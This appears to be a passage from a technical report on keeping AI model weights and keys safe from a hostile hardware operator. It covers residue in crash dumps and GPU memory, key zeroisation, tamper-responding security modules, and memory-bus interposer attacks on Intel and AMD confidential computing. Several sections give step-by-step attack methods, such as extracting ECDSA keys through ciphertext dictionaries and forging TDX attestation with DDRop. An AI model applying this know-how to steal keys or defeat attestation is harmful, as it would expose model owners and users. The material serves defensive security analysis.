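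The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that examined major cyber incidents, concluded in its *Review of the Summer 2023 MEO Intrusion* (2024) that Microsoft did not know how the group had obtained the key. Microsoft had investigated 46 hypotheses, but the panel found that the company had no evidence that the key had been in a crash dump or had left in one. Microsoft told the panel in November 2023 that its September account was inaccurate, but took another four months to correct it publicly.

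Storm-0558 had the key and forged tokens with it. Microsoft also told the panel that the group had broken into its corporate network through an engineer's account in 2021, but it had no direct evidence connecting the two intrusions. The case therefore isn't a proven example of a key stolen from a crash dump, although Microsoft's first account made it look like one. It does show the limits of removing secrets from dumps and scanning for any that remain. Microsoft did both, later found weaknesses in its scanning, and could not establish whether the key came from a dump. A model owner would probably have even less evidence about a machine that someone else runs.

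### Memory that passes to the next user

Data left in memory can also leak while a machine is working normally. Each compute unit in a GPU has a small, fast scratch space called local memory, usually 16 to 64 kilobytes. GPU programs run as a series of short functions called kernels, which load data into this space as needed. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) showed that on GPUs from several manufacturers, one kernel could read data another had left there, even when the two belonged to different users.

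The researchers first tested this with two simple programs. One repeatedly filled local memory with a known value, and the other read local memory without first writing to it and looked for that value. They then replaced the first program with llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models, and ran a 7-billion-parameter model on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT. The second program recovered about 5.5 megabytes each time the GPU ran a kernel, or 181 megabytes per query.

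The listener could use this data to identify which openly available model the victim was running. It then captured the input to the model's last layer, which was small enough to fit in local memory, and used a public copy of the weights to calculate the response. The attacker needed only permission to run programs on the same GPU.

The attack exposed users' conversations more than it exposed weights. Sorensen and Khlaaf considered the last layer's weights too large to steal in full this way. Their method also required the attacker to have the model already, so reconstructing a secret model's responses would take further work. But fragments of weights pass through local memory, so parts of a proprietary model can also leak this way.

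The researchers found the flaw in GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm, and Google confirmed it in some Imagination GPUs. NVIDIA and Arm said their products were unaffected, and two Intel GPUs showed no leak in tests. Earlier researchers had found similar leaks on NVIDIA hardware, which may explain why NVIDIA's products no longer had the problem. By February 2024, Imagination had released a fix and Qualcomm had patched some devices. Apple had fixed its A17 and M3 chips, but a MacBook Air with an M2 chip still appeared vulnerable.

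AMD's repairs took longer. According to its bulletin *GPU Memory Leaks*, revised until July 2025, AMD began offering a new operating mode in May 2024 that prevents processes from running in parallel on the GPU and clears its registers between them. AMD released the driver that isolates virtual machines on its MI300X data-centre accelerator that same month, but did not release the equivalent for the MI210 until June 2025. AMD's *Uninitialized GPU Register Access* prescribes the same mode for a related flaw that could reveal leftover image data, and lists January 2026 fixes for embedded processors.

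This mode slows the GPU when several processes would otherwise share it, and it is off unless an administrator turns it on. On a rented machine, that administrator works for the operator, so a model owner can't assume that an updated driver solves the problem.

The timing of the clearing matters too. SC Media's *AMD, Apple, Qualcomm, Imagination GPUs could leak AI secrets via LeftoverLocals* reports that some devices cleared local memory but remained vulnerable, because a separate kernel did the clearing and a listener could run before it. AMD's Linux driver also uses a small GPU program, described in Phoronix's *AMD "Cleaner Shader" Coming For GFX11.0.3 GPUs To Help Ensure User/App Isolation*, to clear local memory and registers between workloads. This works only if the driver never lets another user's kernel run first.

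*TESSERA* (Naskar, 2026) identifies a similar risk on phones and other small devices. When the operating system interrupts a model partway through its work, decrypted weights can stay in the accelerator's on-chip memory, where the next program may find them. Naskar proposes a circuit that clears this memory and the decryption key before the switch, without relying on the operating system. Clearing 2 megabytes would take an estimated 5.4 microseconds, compared with at least 100 microseconds for an ordinary switch between programs. These figures come from modelling, as the design has not yet been built as a working chip.

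### Which residue matters most

A leftover model key is a better target than leftover weights for an operator who already has the encrypted file. The operator can use the key to decrypt a perfect copy of the weights, whereas weights recovered from faded memory would be damaged. They can also easily test each candidate key on the file.

Prompts remain in the key-value cache, where a language model stores intermediate results for all the text so far to avoid recalculating them for each new word. The keys in this cache are unrelated to cryptographic keys. Someone who obtains the cache and knows the model may be able to reconstruct the text. This matters most when several customers share an accelerator, because serving software reuses the same memory for successive requests.

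An operator who recorded the encrypted weights on their way to the accelerator could decrypt the recording with a session key left in memory after the session ends.

### Keeping residue out of reach

Programs that hold keys shouldn't produce dumps. Operating systems let a program turn off its own core dumps and lock selected memory to keep it out of swap. The model owner also has to turn off dumps of the whole system, since a program's own settings don't affect these. If the keys are in a small separate program, engineers can still debug the rest, but dumps from the main inference program can contain weights and prompts.

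If engineers need those dumps, the machine can encrypt each one under a fresh key, wrap that key under the model owner's public key, and erase the unwrapped key. The operator can then copy the dump but can't read it. The encryption has to happen inside the protected environment, before anything reaches the disk. If the crash has damaged the encryption software, the safe choice is to save nothing. A decrypted dump needs the same protection as the live system, because anyone who opens it can read the secrets.

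A system should clear memory both when a program releases it and when another program receives it. Clearing on release shortens the time a secret is exposed, but a crash or power cut can prevent it. Clearing on allocation stops the next program from reading leftover data, even after a crash, but until then the secret stays in memory, where a cold-boot attack might recover it.

After a power cut, the firmware must clear memory before it lets any other software run. This can be slow on a server with a lot of memory. *PULSAR* (2023) proposes a faster method that overwrites up to 32 rows of a DRAM chip at once, and tests it on ordinary memory modules. The method would stop an attacker who restarts the server with their own software, but not one who has already moved the modules to another machine.

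## How are keys erased in time, and when does erasure fail?

Destroying the few short keys that protect everything else is much faster than overwriting a whole server's memory. This is the main use of zeroisation, the deliberate destruction of keys or other secrets so that nobody can recover them. NIST sets a strict test in its glossary, which is that nobody can recover any information about a key's value once it is destroyed.

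### What FIPS 140-3 requires

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the chips, cards and programs that hold keys and encrypt data. *Tidying Up*, a blog post about erasing keys from one-time-programmable memory, summarises the standard's rules for zeroisation, or erasing secrets. The module must overwrite every secret with zeros, ones or random data, and then treat the erased values as inaccessible. It must also erase any checksums of the secrets, which an attacker could use to test guesses, and indicate when it has finished. The rules cover all unprotected security parameters, including public keys.

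The standard has four levels of physical security, which AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024), a guide for users of one of its chips, describes as follows:

| Level | What the hardware must have |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components with a standard protective coating |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show signs of tampering, and an opaque covering that hides the internal workings |
| 3 | A strong enclosure that resists probing through its openings and erases unprotected secrets immediately if someone tampers with a removable cover or door |
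| 4 | Tamper detection and response over the entire enclosure, and protection against induced faults |

Levels 3 and 4 also cover the abnormal temperatures and voltages used in fault injection. At Level 3, the manufacturer can either build in circuits that protect the module under these conditions or have the module tested in a laboratory to confirm that it stays secure. Level 4 requires the circuits.

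Level 2 does little for a model owner who distrusts the operator. A broken seal is useful only if someone honest inspects it, and on a customer's premises the inspector usually works for the customer. Level 3 hardware can destroy its keys without anyone's help, but an attacker might drill through a wall instead of opening the covers, which Level 4 is meant to detect as well.

ISO/IEC (2012), the international standard behind FIPS 140-3, covers settings that range from a guarded facility to "a completely unprotected location". For the model owner, even a locked, guarded server room is closer to an unprotected location, because the guards answer to the operator.

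Level 1 also allows procedural zeroisation, in which a person follows written instructions, for example to reformat a disk. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* confirmed in September 2025 that this is a Level 1 provision. Procedural zeroisation suits an honest operator who is retiring a server, but a hostile operator can ignore the instructions.

### Destroying the key instead of the data

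Cryptographic erasure makes encrypted data unreadable by destroying the key, so the terabyte of encrypted weights can stay on the operator's disk.

*Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) updates NIST's 2014 advice on erasing storage media. It refers readers to other standards for most erasure techniques but still covers cryptographic erasure itself. It now recommends destroying the keys by the international standard's zeroisation methods (NIST, 2025). It also discusses when cryptographic erasure is acceptable if someone outside the device manages the keys.

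With a chain of wrapped keys, the machine has to destroy the private key at the top of the chain. If it erases only the model key from memory, an operator who recorded the wrapped keys on their way in could get the machine to unwrap them again, or steal the private key and unwrap them elsewhere. Destroying the private key prevents both, provided no other copy exists. The owner's key service keeps its own copy of the model key, so the owner can still send it to another machine.

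Cryptographic erasure doesn't affect the plaintext weights in an accelerator's memory, which remain readable until something overwrites them or they fade.

### How long erasure takes

Suppose a slow security controller runs at 100 MHz and writes eight bytes per clock cycle. It can overwrite a 32-byte key in four cycles, or 40 nanoseconds.

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, with a peak bandwidth of about 3.35 terabytes per second by NVIDIA's published specifications. The time to overwrite all of it is at least

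80 GB ÷ 3,350 GB/s ≈ 0.024 s

or 24 milliseconds. The real figure will be higher, since no memory sustains its peak rate and the accelerator has to process the clearing commands.

Overwriting a terabyte takes 200 seconds on a solid-state drive that writes five gigabytes per second and about 67 minutes on a hard disk that writes 250 megabytes per second.

An attacker can pull a plug in about a second. What matters is how much warning the machine gets. Intel's design guide for desktop power supplies requires a signal at least one millisecond before the output voltage fails, which gives a useful minimum:

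| What the machine overwrites | Time needed | Share finished in 1 millisecond |
|---|---|---|
| A 32-byte key | 40 nanoseconds | All of it |
| 80 GB of accelerator memory | At least 24 milliseconds | At most 4% |
| 1 TB on a solid-state drive | 200 seconds | 0.0005% |

If a sensor on the server's lid gives one second of warning, the machine might also have time to clear the accelerator's memory, but it could not overwrite the disk. An attacker who cuts the wires between the power supply and the motherboard can remove even the one-millisecond warning, leaving only the charge in the board's capacitors.

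Encrypting memory changes these figures, because the machine then has to destroy only the memory key. A confidential virtual machine's system memory is already encrypted. An accelerator would have the same advantage only if it encrypted its high-bandwidth memory, and accounts conflict on whether NVIDIA's Blackwell chips do.

For the model key, the machine can avoid the race altogether by erasing the key as soon as the weights have loaded.

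### How security modules respond to tampering

A hardware security module (HSM) is a device that stores keys and uses them on request without revealing them. Banks, for example, use HSMs to check card PINs. Many HSMs destroy their keys when they detect an attempt to open the device, which is called tamper response.

IBM's 4758, a plug-in card from the late 1990s, is one of the best-documented devices of this kind. It was the first device to reach the top level of FIPS 140-1, an earlier version of the standard. A flexible sheet of fine conductive lines surrounds its processor and memory, and resin covers the sheet. If a drill breaks a line or connects two, the sheet's electrical properties change, and a monitoring circuit detects the change.

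The card keeps its most sensitive secrets in a small memory that needs constant power. When a sensor trips, a circuit cuts that power, which erases them. Batteries keep the memory and sensors running when the card is out of its server, so an attacker can't disable the protection by unplugging the card.

Other sensors detect abnormal voltage, low temperature and X-rays. Without them, an attacker could use cold to slow the memory's decay, or radiation to leave a lasting trace of its contents, while the card was erasing the keys. Some other modules have light sensors that detect when someone opens the case, which is normally dark inside.

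General-purpose chips can include part of this protection. AMD supplies a circuit called SecMon that can monitor a chip's JTAG port and erase a key in battery-backed memory. The equipment manufacturer has to build SecMon into the product and connect any other sensors, and is also responsible for the coating and enclosure.

The best-known attack on the 4758 exploited its software without opening the card, so the tamper sensors had nothing to detect. In 2001, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton at the University of Cambridge found that IBM's banking software for the card accepted a sequence of legitimate commands that weakened the protection of its keys. A dishonest bank employee with the right permissions could export the keys and crack them with inexpensive hardware. IBM later corrected the software.

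Tamper sensors can also leave an important part of a device unprotected. In 2008, Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson, also at Cambridge, examined two widely used card-payment terminals that had passed security evaluations. Sensors kept the terminals' keys safe but did not fully protect the connection that carried card details and PINs, the data the terminals existed to protect. The researchers could tap that connection without triggering an erasure.

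The same problem affects a model owner who puts an HSM in an ordinary inference server. The module can protect the model key well, but the server needs that key, or the decrypted weights, to run the model. Once either leaves the module, the module's sensors no longer protect it. A tamper-responding enclosure would have to contain the accelerators too, which would make it much harder to build.

### How NVIDIA's accelerators clear their memory

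NVIDIA's driver normally clears memory that a program has released by sending commands to the copy engines, the circuits that move data around the chip. In confidential mode, the commands pass through memory that the operator can alter, so the driver instead sends them to SEC2, a security processor that can check that they are genuine.

Gu and colleagues traced this process on an H100 by intercepting the driver's signing functions:

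1. When software releases a large block of memory, the driver divides it into chunks and prepares commands to fill each one with zeros.
2. The driver signs the commands with a session key that it shares with SEC2, and places them in shared memory.
3. SEC2 checks each signature before clearing the chunk. It then signals the driver, which can reuse the space that held the signature.
4. After the last chunk, the accelerator flushes its caches and signals that the whole block is clear.

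The signatures stop an operator from changing a command so that it clears the wrong addresses. However, the commands are not encrypted, so an operator can see when the accelerator clears memory. The completion signals have no protection. SEC2 can decrypt data but can't encrypt it, and the driver has no keys for protecting messages that SEC2 sends back. Gu and colleagues conclude that an attacker on the host could tamper with these signals.

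A forged signal might cause the driver to treat memory as clear when it still contains data. The researchers did not show that an attacker could recover weights this way. The damage would probably be limited in the setup they tested, because one confidential virtual machine had the whole accelerator and any leftover data would normally go to another program in that virtual machine. The flaw would matter more if a system relied on the signal before giving the memory to a different customer.

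Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the session keys protecting the virtual machine and the accelerator are in slots the hypervisor can't reach, and that the hardware destroys them when the virtual machine ends and at a reset. Encrypted traffic that an operator recorded earlier should then be useless.

A hostile operator may kill the virtual machine before its driver can send any clearing commands, so protecting the weights then depends on what happens at the next reset. NVIDIA's patents, as Gu and colleagues read them, describe SEC2 deleting all session keys and wiping the accelerator's memory before that memory becomes visible to the rest of the system. If the chips work this way, an operator gains little by restarting the machine abruptly. But a patent is not evidence that the finished product follows the design. A model owner would want an independent test that cuts an accelerator's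 power during inference, restores it and checks whether anything remains readable.

### Overwrites that miss the secret

A program can contain correct code for erasing a key and still leave the key in memory. Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, speed programs up by removing work that can't affect the result. Suppose a function decrypts the weights, fills the memory that held the key with zeros, and finishes. Nothing in the program reads those zeros, so the compiler may delete the instruction that writes them. This is easy to miss because the source code looks right and a test version compiled without optimisation does erase the key. Programmers can avoid the problem by using functions that compilers must preserve, such as `memset_explicit` in the 2023 version of the C language.

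That overwrite still removes only one copy of the key. The program may have moved the key through the processor's registers and left another copy elsewhere in memory. The program must also erase the expanded AES key schedule. Languages such as Java move data automatically, so a programmer may not know where every copy is.

When software overwrites a key with zeros, the processor usually writes them to its cache first and updates the memory chips later. If the power fails in between, the chips may still hold the key, and a cold-boot attack could recover it. The software therefore has to flush the cache before it treats the key as erased, as NVIDIA's design does after the last chunk.

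Overwriting may also fail on a solid-state drive. To spread wear evenly, the drive's controller writes new data to fresh cells and leaves the old data in place until it needs the space. If the operating system has moved a key to swap, overwriting the swap file may leave the original key on the drive. Encrypting swap under a temporary key that the machine discards at shutdown avoids the problem.

### Keys imprinted in memory cells

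A memory cell that holds the same value for years can change physically, so it tends to return to that value when the power comes back. Ross Anderson describes a bank's security module that had stored the same master keys for many years. When it was switched on, about 90% of the relevant memory bits took the values of the old keys.

An attacker can easily correct the remaining errors. Suppose the key has 56 bits, as in the old DES cipher, and six of them are wrong. The number of ways to choose those six is

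C(56, 6) = 32,468,436

A modern computer can try that many keys in seconds. Without the imprint, the attacker would have about 7 × 10¹⁶ possibilities.

Erasing the key just before an attack doesn't remove the imprint. The module has to prevent imprinting by regularly moving the key or inverting its bits, so that each cell holds a one for about as long as it holds a zero. Imprinting threatens long-lived keys more than session keys, which may last only hours. An identity key in fuses is permanent by design, so these measures can't protect it.

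### Power failures and false alarms

An erasure routine needs electricity to run. HSMs have batteries to supply it, but ordinary servers generally have no such backup for their security processors. They rely on secrets fading from memory after power is lost and on firmware that clears memory at the next start. Cold-boot attacks exploit the weaknesses of this approach.

Sensitive tamper sensors can also trigger when there is no attack. IBM warned customers that the 4758's sensors could permanently disable the card if it went outside its specified conditions, even during shipping or storage, so a cold delivery van could destroy a working card. A less sensitive sensor would cause fewer accidents but might miss a careful attack.

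How much disruption a false alarm causes depends on how the owner can restore the machine. Palo Alto Networks' *Zeroization Process* describes network devices that will no longer power up after zeroisation, so the customer has to use the company's returns process. If its own identity key had survived, an inference server with a network connection could recover much faster by proving its state to the owner's key service again, receiving a new copy of the erased key and reloading the weights. Owners of such servers can therefore use sensitive alarms. A robot in a remote area might be out of use until someone could reach it.

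A hostile operator could also trigger the alarm deliberately, but would gain little over simply switching the machine off.

### When people have to do the erasing

On 1 April 2001, a US Navy EP-3E surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan Island and made an emergency landing at a Chinese military airfield. Its 24 crew members had less than an hour to destroy their computers, recordings, documents and cryptographic material. They threw some items out of the aircraft, attacked equipment with an axe and poured coffee into some machines.

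The crew did not finish destroying the material on board. A review by the Navy and the National Security Agency, completed that July and made public in 2017, found that they had little training in emergency destruction. The aircraft also lacked a standard way to destroy its computers and storage media quickly. The reviewers had to assume that China had obtained much of what remained.

The crew were loyal and knew that capture was coming. A model owner can't count on either condition in a customer's server room. If an inference machine's disks hold only ciphertext, staff don't need to destroy them. A single control could erase the keys and then clear the accelerators. Staff would still need to practise using it, and someone would have to decide in advance who may use it without asking permission. If the operator is hostile or under legal compulsion, the hardware has to start the erasure itself.

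## Does memory encryption withstand someone who can touch the memory bus?

A running machine can't erase the keys it is using. While a confidential virtual machine runs, its keys and data constantly travel between the processor and the memory modules over wires called the memory bus. In most servers the modules plug into sockets that a technician can reach in minutes, so encryption has to protect everything on the bus. Between October 2025 and September 2026, researchers published four attacks that defeat this protection with home-made hardware. In each attack, a small circuit called an interposer sits between a memory module and its socket.

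### How Intel and AMD encrypt memory

The encryption engine is part of the memory controller, inside the processor. It encrypts each cache line (a block of 64 bytes) as it leaves for memory and decrypts it when it comes back. Data in the processor's caches is in plaintext, and programs don't need to handle the encryption themselves.

Intel's SGX (Software Guard Extensions) uses such an engine to protect an enclave, usually one part of a program, such as the part that handles keys. Intel's TDX encrypts each virtual machine under its own key. AMD's SEV-SNP does the same, according to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the technology. SGX on servers instead encrypts every enclave under the same key and relies on access checks inside the processor to keep enclaves apart.

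Memory protection can offer three separate guarantees:

- Confidentiality means that someone who sees the ciphertext can't work out the data.
- Integrity means that the processor notices if someone has altered the ciphertext.
- Freshness means that data read from memory is the latest version written, not an old copy.

Freshness is the easiest property to overlook. Suppose a program stores "debugging allowed" at some address and later overwrites it with "debugging forbidden". If an attacker puts the old ciphertext back, an integrity check can accept it, because the processor produced that ciphertext for that address. The program will then carry on with debugging allowed.

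### The counter tree that servers gave up

The first version of SGX, for desktop and laptop processors, offered all three guarantees. It kept a version number for every 64-byte line and increased it at each write. *Secure Scattered Memory* (2024) gives the encryption as

ciphertext = plaintext ⊕ AES(address ‖ version)

where ⊕ combines two values bit by bit and AES uses a secret key. Because the version number changes, AES produces a new mask each time, and the ciphertext changes even if the program writes the same data again. The engine also stored a message authentication code (MAC) with each line. A MAC is a short tag that only someone with the secret key can compute, so altered data fails the check.

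The version numbers don't all fit on the processor, so most are stored in ordinary memory. An attacker could then restore an old line together with its old version number and MAC, and everything would match. SGX prevented this with a tree of counters. Each group of version numbers has a counter above it, each group of those counters has another, and so on up to a few counters on the processor chip. To restore an old line, an attacker would have to restore every counter above it, including those on the chip, which the attacker can't change.

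The tree made memory slower because the processor had to fetch several counters to check one line. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025; first published by Intel in March 2021) explains that each extra level multiplies the protected memory by eight. Going from 128 megabytes to a terabyte, about 8,000 times as much, would also take five more levels unless the chip stored more counters. The version numbers alone, at eight bytes for each 64-byte line, would fill an eighth of the memory.

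Intel's customers wanted to run whole applications inside enclaves, so for servers Intel removed the tree and switched to a simpler cipher mode, AES-XTS. The protected memory available to SGX rose from 256 megabytes on an earlier server platform to 512 gigabytes per processor, according to an Intel support note. The slowdown fell to a small encryption delay at each memory access.

Johnson and colleagues say the server design protects confidentiality, integrity and freshness against software attacks, but only confidentiality against hardware attacks. A footnote limits even that to an attacker who sees the ciphertext once, and not while the system is changing the data. An interposer on a running server captures the ciphertext repeatedly, so this claim doesn't cover it. Intel had therefore described the weakness more than four years before anyone published an attack on it.

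### Why the same data gives the same ciphertext

AES-XTS encrypts memory in blocks of 16 bytes. Designers created it for disks, where it's useful for a block to keep its size and need no extra stored data. For a block of plaintext P, the formula is

T = AES_K₂(address) ⊗ αʲ

C = AES_K₁(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

K₁ and K₂ are secret keys, *j* is the block's position within the larger unit that the address identifies, α is a fixed constant, and ⊗ is a multiplication defined on 128-bit blocks. T is called the tweak. AMD's Zen 3 servers use XEX, a close relative of this mode, and *AMD SEV-SNP* describes a switch to XTS in the next generation, Genoa.

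The tweak makes the same data encrypt to different ciphertext at different addresses. Without it, an observer could find every block of zeros in memory by looking for the most common ciphertext. But the tweak depends only on the address and a fixed key, so the encryption is deterministic. If K₁, K₂, the address, *j* and P are the same, C is the same too.

Suppose a program writes A to an address, then B, then A again. An observer on the bus might see the ciphertexts X, Y and X, and could tell that the first value had returned without knowing what it was. An attacker who can get the program to write known values to that address can record the ciphertext of each in a dictionary and use it to look up later ciphertexts.

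A dictionary works only if the list of possible values is short. A 16-byte block of model weights can take 2¹²⁸ values, so nobody can read weights off the bus this way. Cryptographic software is more exposed because it repeatedly uses the key to pick values from short lists.

### From repeated ciphertext to a signing key

The keys that sign SGX and TDX attestation reports use ECDSA, the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm. The signer has a private key *d*. To sign a message whose hash is *h*, the signer picks a secret random number *k*, called the nonce, and uses elliptic-curve arithmetic to compute a number *r* from it. The signer then computes

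s = (h + r·d)/k mod n

where *n* is a fixed public number and "mod *n*" means working with remainders after division by *n*. The signature consists of *r* and *s*, which anyone may see. The nonce has to stay secret, because someone who learns it can rearrange the equation to get the private key:

d = (s·k − h)/r mod n

Take n = 23, h = 5, r = 7, k = 4 and s = 17. These are toy numbers, and the example takes *r* as given instead of computing it from a curve. Then

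d = (17 × 4 − 5)/7 = 63/7 = 9 mod 23

Signing with this key gives (5 + 7 × 9)/4 = 17, which matches *s*. In real use, *n* has about 78 digits, so guessing *k* or *d* is hopeless, but once *k* is known, calculating *d* takes just as few steps as it does here.

Deterministic encryption can reveal *k* while the software computes *r*. To save time, the software splits *k* into short chunks and looks up each one in a table of precomputed values. With four-bit chunks, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit nonce has 64 chunks. The choice of entry could leak, so programmers write constant-time code, whose timing and memory addresses don't depend on the secret. Such code might read all 16 entries for each chunk and keep only the one it needs.

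The code still has to copy that entry somewhere, usually into the same working variable each time. If the variable is written to memory, its ciphertext takes one of only 16 values. An attacker with a dictionary of those values can recover the nonce chunk by chunk, then calculate the private key from a single signature.

### WireTap and Battering RAM

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed WireTap, a passive attack on servers with DDR4 memory and Intel's third-generation Xeon processors. The interposer reads traffic on the memory bus without changing it. The researchers slowed the bus to 1,333 million transfers per second, less than half its normal top speed, so that cheap equipment could keep up. The equipment cost about $1,000, according to Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test instruments.

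Researchers used a dictionary of ciphertexts to extract the ECDSA key with which an SGX machine signs its attestation reports. The Hacker News (2025) quotes them as saying that someone with the stolen key could then "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" while running the code without SGX's protection. However, the interposer can't change anything in memory, and a bus running at less than half speed is a sign that something is wrong.

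Battering RAM, which researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham disclosed the same month, is an active attack on DDR4. Its interposer, which cost less than $50, interferes with the address signals so that two addresses lead to the same memory cells, a condition called aliasing. An attacker can write to protected memory through the second address, or copy ciphertext and put it back later.

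The same KU Leuven team had already used aliasing in its 2024 BadRAM attack, and Intel and AMD responded with fixes that included checking for aliases at start-up. Battering RAM's interposer behaves normally during start-up and creates the aliases after the checks have finished. KU Leuven presents the attack as evidence that the fixes left the underlying hardware exposed.

Server SGX was compromised most severely because its enclaves share a key. In principle, an attacker can record a victim's ciphertext, wait until the same address belongs to their own enclave, put the ciphertext back, and have the processor decrypt it. In a conference abstract, De Meulemeester (2026) reports reading and writing plaintext anywhere in SGX's protected memory. The team also extracted the key underlying the machine's attestation. On AMD's SEV-SNP, they forged attestation reports and planted backdoors in protected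 virtual machines, even with the latest firmware. However, the method depends on how DDR4 sends addresses and isn't practical on DDR5, which newer servers use.

### TEE.fail

Later in October 2025, the Georgia Tech and Purdue group extended passive listening to DDR5, and so to TDX. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built their interposer and recording equipment for under $1,000, using outdated logic analysers (instruments that record digital signals) bought second-hand. Earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000, a figure that goes back to *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*. In that paper, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2019) observed only the addresses that an enclave used, which travel unencrypted.

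The equipment could record just one memory channel, while Intel's servers need at least eight modules before they will turn on SGX or TDX. Chuang and colleagues got around this by controlling the software on the host:

1. They worked out how the processor spreads addresses over the modules, then changed the operating system so that the data they wanted was on the channel they were recording.
2. They kept flushing the processor's caches, which forced the data out onto the bus.
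3. They paused and resumed the protected code at chosen points, so that the recording lined up with the operation they wanted to see.

The researchers attacked the Provisioning Certification Enclave, a small Intel-signed program that is part of every SGX and TDX attestation. It holds the machine's Provisioning Certification Key, which certifies the attestation key that signs individual reports. They recorded one signing operation, matched the ciphertexts to entries in the lookup table, and calculated the Provisioning Certification Key.

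The machine was fully patched, and Intel's attestation service rated it "UpToDate", the best status. With its certification key, the researchers could approve their own attestation keys and sign any SGX or TDX report on any computer. Like the keys that Buhren and Krachenfels extracted from AMD's chips, such a key can come from a server the attacker bought for the purpose, so later victims would find no interposer on the machines they use.

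The stolen key also undermined NVIDIA's attestation. An accelerator can prove that it is a genuine chip in confidential mode, but only the processor can prove that protected software is controlling it. Chuang and colleagues forged the processor's report and presented an NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. They tested this on a programming notebook host and a language model front end, both built with dstack, a toolkit for running software under TDX. Both applications passed NVIDIA's attestation while their workloads ran without any TEE protection.

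A key service that accepted the two reports would send the model's key to an unprotected machine, even though the attack extracted nothing from the NVIDIA chip and did not break its encryption.

Protecting Intel's attestation enclaves better would not be enough, as the group showed on Secret Network, a blockchain that uses SGX to keep its data confidential. Every machine that validates transactions holds a copy of the same master key inside an enclave. Without using the attestation keys, the researchers recorded the memory traffic of the network's own enclave, extracted a private key from it, and used that key to obtain the master key for the whole network. The private key that unwraps a model's key on an inference machine could be exposed in a similar way if the software handles it with lookup tables.

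AMD's SEV-SNP used to let the hypervisor read, but not change, a virtual machine's ciphertext. Wilke's doctoral thesis at the University of Lübeck describes how an attacker could learn secrets by watching the ciphertext for repeats. SGX and TDX block software from reading the ciphertext, and AMD added a similar barrier, called ciphertext hiding, to its Zen 5 servers. The barrier doesn't stop an interposer, which reads the ciphertext from the wires. Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, running in a confidential virtual machine on Zen 5, even though the library's ECDSA code was constant-time.

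### DDRop

An attack disclosed in September 2026 brought active interference to DDR5. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an interposer that drops selected writes to memory. It corrupts a write command slightly so that the memory module rejects it, then blocks the module's error signal. The processor carries on as if the write had succeeded. When it next reads that address, it gets the old data, which decrypts correctly.

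The parts for one DDRop interposer and its controller cost $159 in a batch of ten, excluding assembly and research. Earlier DDR5 equipment was bulky and needed a slower bus, but DDRop is a compact board that works at full speed. Someone has to visit the server once, for a few minutes, to install it. An attacker who also controls the host's software can do everything else remotely.

The main result on TDX concerns page tables, which translate the addresses a virtual machine uses into real locations in memory. An ordinary hypervisor manages these tables and can map any memory it likes. TDX hands the tables for protected memory to the TDX module, a piece of trusted Intel firmware, which encrypts them under the virtual machine's key. DDRop corrupts them in four steps:

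1. The attacker starts a virtual machine of their own and prepares a page of encrypted memory that will decrypt into page-table entries of the attacker's choice.
2. The attacker's hypervisor offers this page to the TDX module for use as a new page table.
3. The TDX module fills the page with empty entries, but the interposer drops those writes.
4. The processor reads the page and uses the attacker's entries.

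This works every time, and afterwards the attacker's virtual machine can reach any physical address. It can write to memory it shouldn't have access to, but it can't simply read another virtual machine's data, because the processor would decrypt the data with the wrong key.

De Meulemeester and colleagues used this to switch a victim's virtual machine into debug mode. TDX keeps the debug setting in a control structure in memory, encrypted under the victim's key. When the attacker overwrites the setting, the new value decrypts to random bits, so the debug bit has a 50% chance of being on. If attempts are independent, at least one of four succeeds about 94% of the time. The hypervisor can then use Intel's normal debugging commands to copy the victim's memory in plaintext. The attacker then restores the original ciphertext, and the victim keeps running with its attestation status unchanged.

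On an inference server, that copy could include the session key for traffic to the accelerator, and the model key if the machine had not yet erased it.

In their other case study, the attacker doesn't need a victim's virtual machine. They launch their own, containing any backdoor, and use the corrupted page tables to overwrite its launch measurement (the record of what software it started with) with the measurement of software a model owner trusts. When the virtual machine requests an attestation report, the TDX module signs the false measurement. The signature is genuine and no attestation key has been stolen, so Intel has no leaked key to revoke.

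Intel offers a stronger setting for TDX, called cryptographic integrity, but it stops only one of these attacks. By default, TDX uses logical integrity, which marks memory as protected without computing a MAC for it. Cryptographic integrity adds a MAC to each 64-byte line. If someone writes to a line under one key and the processor reads it under another, the MAC check fails. According to *TME-Box* (2024), the processor then either returns a fixed pattern or raises an error. The check prevents the debug attack, which depends on writing to memory that belongs to a different key.

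Cryptographic integrity doesn't prevent the forged measurement. The attacker's page tables, control structure and measurement all use the attacker's key, so the MACs match. A MAC also doesn't show whether data is current, because a dropped write leaves the old data and its old MAC in place. Cryptographic integrity therefore helps an owner whose software is already running, but gives no assurance to an owner deciding whether to send a key.

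The researchers found that DDRop also affects server SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP, since neither checks freshness. The effect on AMD is smaller, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. De Meulemeester and colleagues show that they can interfere with AMD's protected virtual machines, but claim forged attestation only for TDX. However, the Battering RAM attack had already been used to forge attestation reports on older AMD servers.

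### Whose problem is physical access?

Intel and AMD do not dispute the results, but say these products do not promise to stop physical attacks. In its reply to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel pointed to its 2021 paper and said it would not list the attacks in the public catalogue of security flaws. It recommended cryptographic integrity as additional protection against aliasing, and advised customers to understand the physical security of the machines they trust. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats this position and lists the fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and the Xeon 6 as the processors concerned. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations. Both companies gave the same answer to DDRop.

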